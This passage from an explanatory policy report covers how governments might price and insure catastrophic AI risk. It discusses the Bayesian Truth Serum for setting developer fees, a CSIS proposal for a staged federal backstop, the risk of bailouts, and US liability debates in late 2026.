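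Experts may have little reason to think hard about the answers, and developers have a reason to lie. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model trained with a certain amount of computing power has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster.
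2. Each also predicts how the other experts will answer.
3. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30% say yes and they predicted 15%, the bonus for saying yes is the logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. Those who say no lose about 0.19, because 70% gave that answer and the experts predicted 85%.
4. Experts also earn money for accurate predictions about the others.

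People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high therefore expects that answer to be more common than the other experts predict, and earns the most on average by giving it. This holds only if the expert believes enough of the others are honest. Trout proposes that independent experts greatly outnumber developers, that each developer's answers be ignored when its own fee is set, and that collusion carry heavy fines.

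The method gives experts a reason to answer honestly, but they can still all make the same mistake. There has been no AI catastrophe to check their answers against, and collecting more answers doesn't make up for that. If they put the chance of disaster ten times too low, the fee will be ten times too low as well.

Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently the developer's methods use it. A fee based only on this would repeat the fault of the nuclear fees, since a developer could reduce it by training a smaller model but not by making the same model safer. Trout also refers to individualised fees, and the scheme needs them to reward good safeguards.

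Like any payment made before a disaster, the fee should include the risk premium. Suppose that, according to the survey, a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion loss described earlier, a tenth of total consumption, so the expected loss is $100 million. With γ at 4, the fee should be about $124 million if the government would share the loss equally among everyone, and about $467 million if one person in five would bear it without compensation. A government with a credible plan for compensating victims could therefore charge a lower fee.

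Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research. Each developer would contribute to the projects it found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $9 million, the project gets $9 million and no public money. If nine developers give $1 million each, the project gets $81 million, $72 million of it from the government. This favours research that helps the whole industry, but it also rewards developers that agree to support one another's projects, so Trout's proposal would also need strong rules against collusion.

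A government's usual financial reason for charging a fee is to reduce its own future bills. That reason does not apply to the risk of extinction, because no government could pay compensation afterwards. Its reason for charging the fee would have to be to protect people's lives.

### A staged federal backstop

A CSIS paper proposed in September 2026 that Congress prepare a backstop for AI but wait for better data before putting it into effect. The proposal follows the Price-Anderson model and takes its illustrative figures from Trout and colleagues. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool would pay for losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay beyond that.

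The data would come from a new database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously in return for some protection from penalties, as pilots have done with near misses since 1976. The law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance regulators would also record which AI losses insurers now exclude, so Congress would know what a backstop needs to cover.

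CSIS wants the law to specify which model failures count, how large the losses must be, and who decides. Otherwise, these questions would be argued in court for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

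Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs this kind of help. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialised market is developing, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out.

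But a promise that turns out not to be needed still exposes taxpayers to risk in the meantime, and it may lead developers and their customers to take less care. Abraham and Sharkey's optimism also fits ordinary claims better than economy-wide losses, since insurers could pay for thousands of chatbot errors and still be unable to cover a $1 trillion disaster.

The backstop would rely heavily on taxpayers in such a disaster. If the industry pool held $30 billion, the private layers would cover about 3% of a $1 trillion loss, and the government would pay the rest. So the size of the private layers matters mainly for preventing losses, and the government should charge for its layer.

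### Subsidies and bailouts

A backstop can easily become a gift to developers. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, and ignore any fall in its value:

| Arrangement | Shareholders pay | Taxpayers pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no backstop | $300 billion | $0 | $700 billion |
| Full liability, with a government top-up | $300 billion | $700 billion | $0 |
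| Liability capped at $200 billion, with a government top-up | $200 billion | $800 billion | $0 |

The government top-up does not change the shareholders' incentives, because they still lose everything. The cap saves them $100 billion if the disaster happens. At a 1% chance each year, that protection is worth about $1 billion a year in expected losses alone. A government can therefore compensate victims without protecting the developer's owners, and should separate the two when designing a backstop.

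Trout and colleagues argue that taxpayers already carry much of this risk. A government cannot credibly promise to let victims go without relief or to let a critical industry collapse, so developers and their customers may expect help regardless of the law. An explicit scheme at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as stronger security, more disclosure and a yearly payment. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. No private company could produce these results.

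This is a good argument for charging for an existing guarantee, but a weaker one for enlarging it. If the fee is too low, an explicit promise may encourage more risk-taking than a vague expectation of rescue, because lenders and customers can rely on it. The government could limit this by leaving businesses to bear part of their own losses, so that they still have a reason to arrange backups for their AI models.

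The government may also have to keep a failed developer's models running because hospitals and banks depend on them. It can do this without saving the shareholders, as regulators do when they take over a failing bank and keep its branches open.

### Official action in late 2026

Congress had not created a backstop for AI losses by early December 2026. The US government was still deciding how far it wanted developers to be liable. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts warned that there were few precedents for deciding whether a developer or its customer should pay when an AI agent causes harm.

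The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers on October 9 that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. A month later, its officials recommended that agencies ease liability to make companies more willing to disclose problems, Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

Some Democrats in Congress want the opposite. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers. It also describes a separate framework on catastrophic risks, proposed by the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

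The task force's recommendation could help or harm prevention, depending on how agencies carry it out. If agencies only bar the use of a developer's report as evidence against it, victims can still sue with other evidence, and insurers gain the data they need to set prices. If agencies excuse a developer from paying for any harm it reports, developers lose much of their financial reason to prevent that harm.
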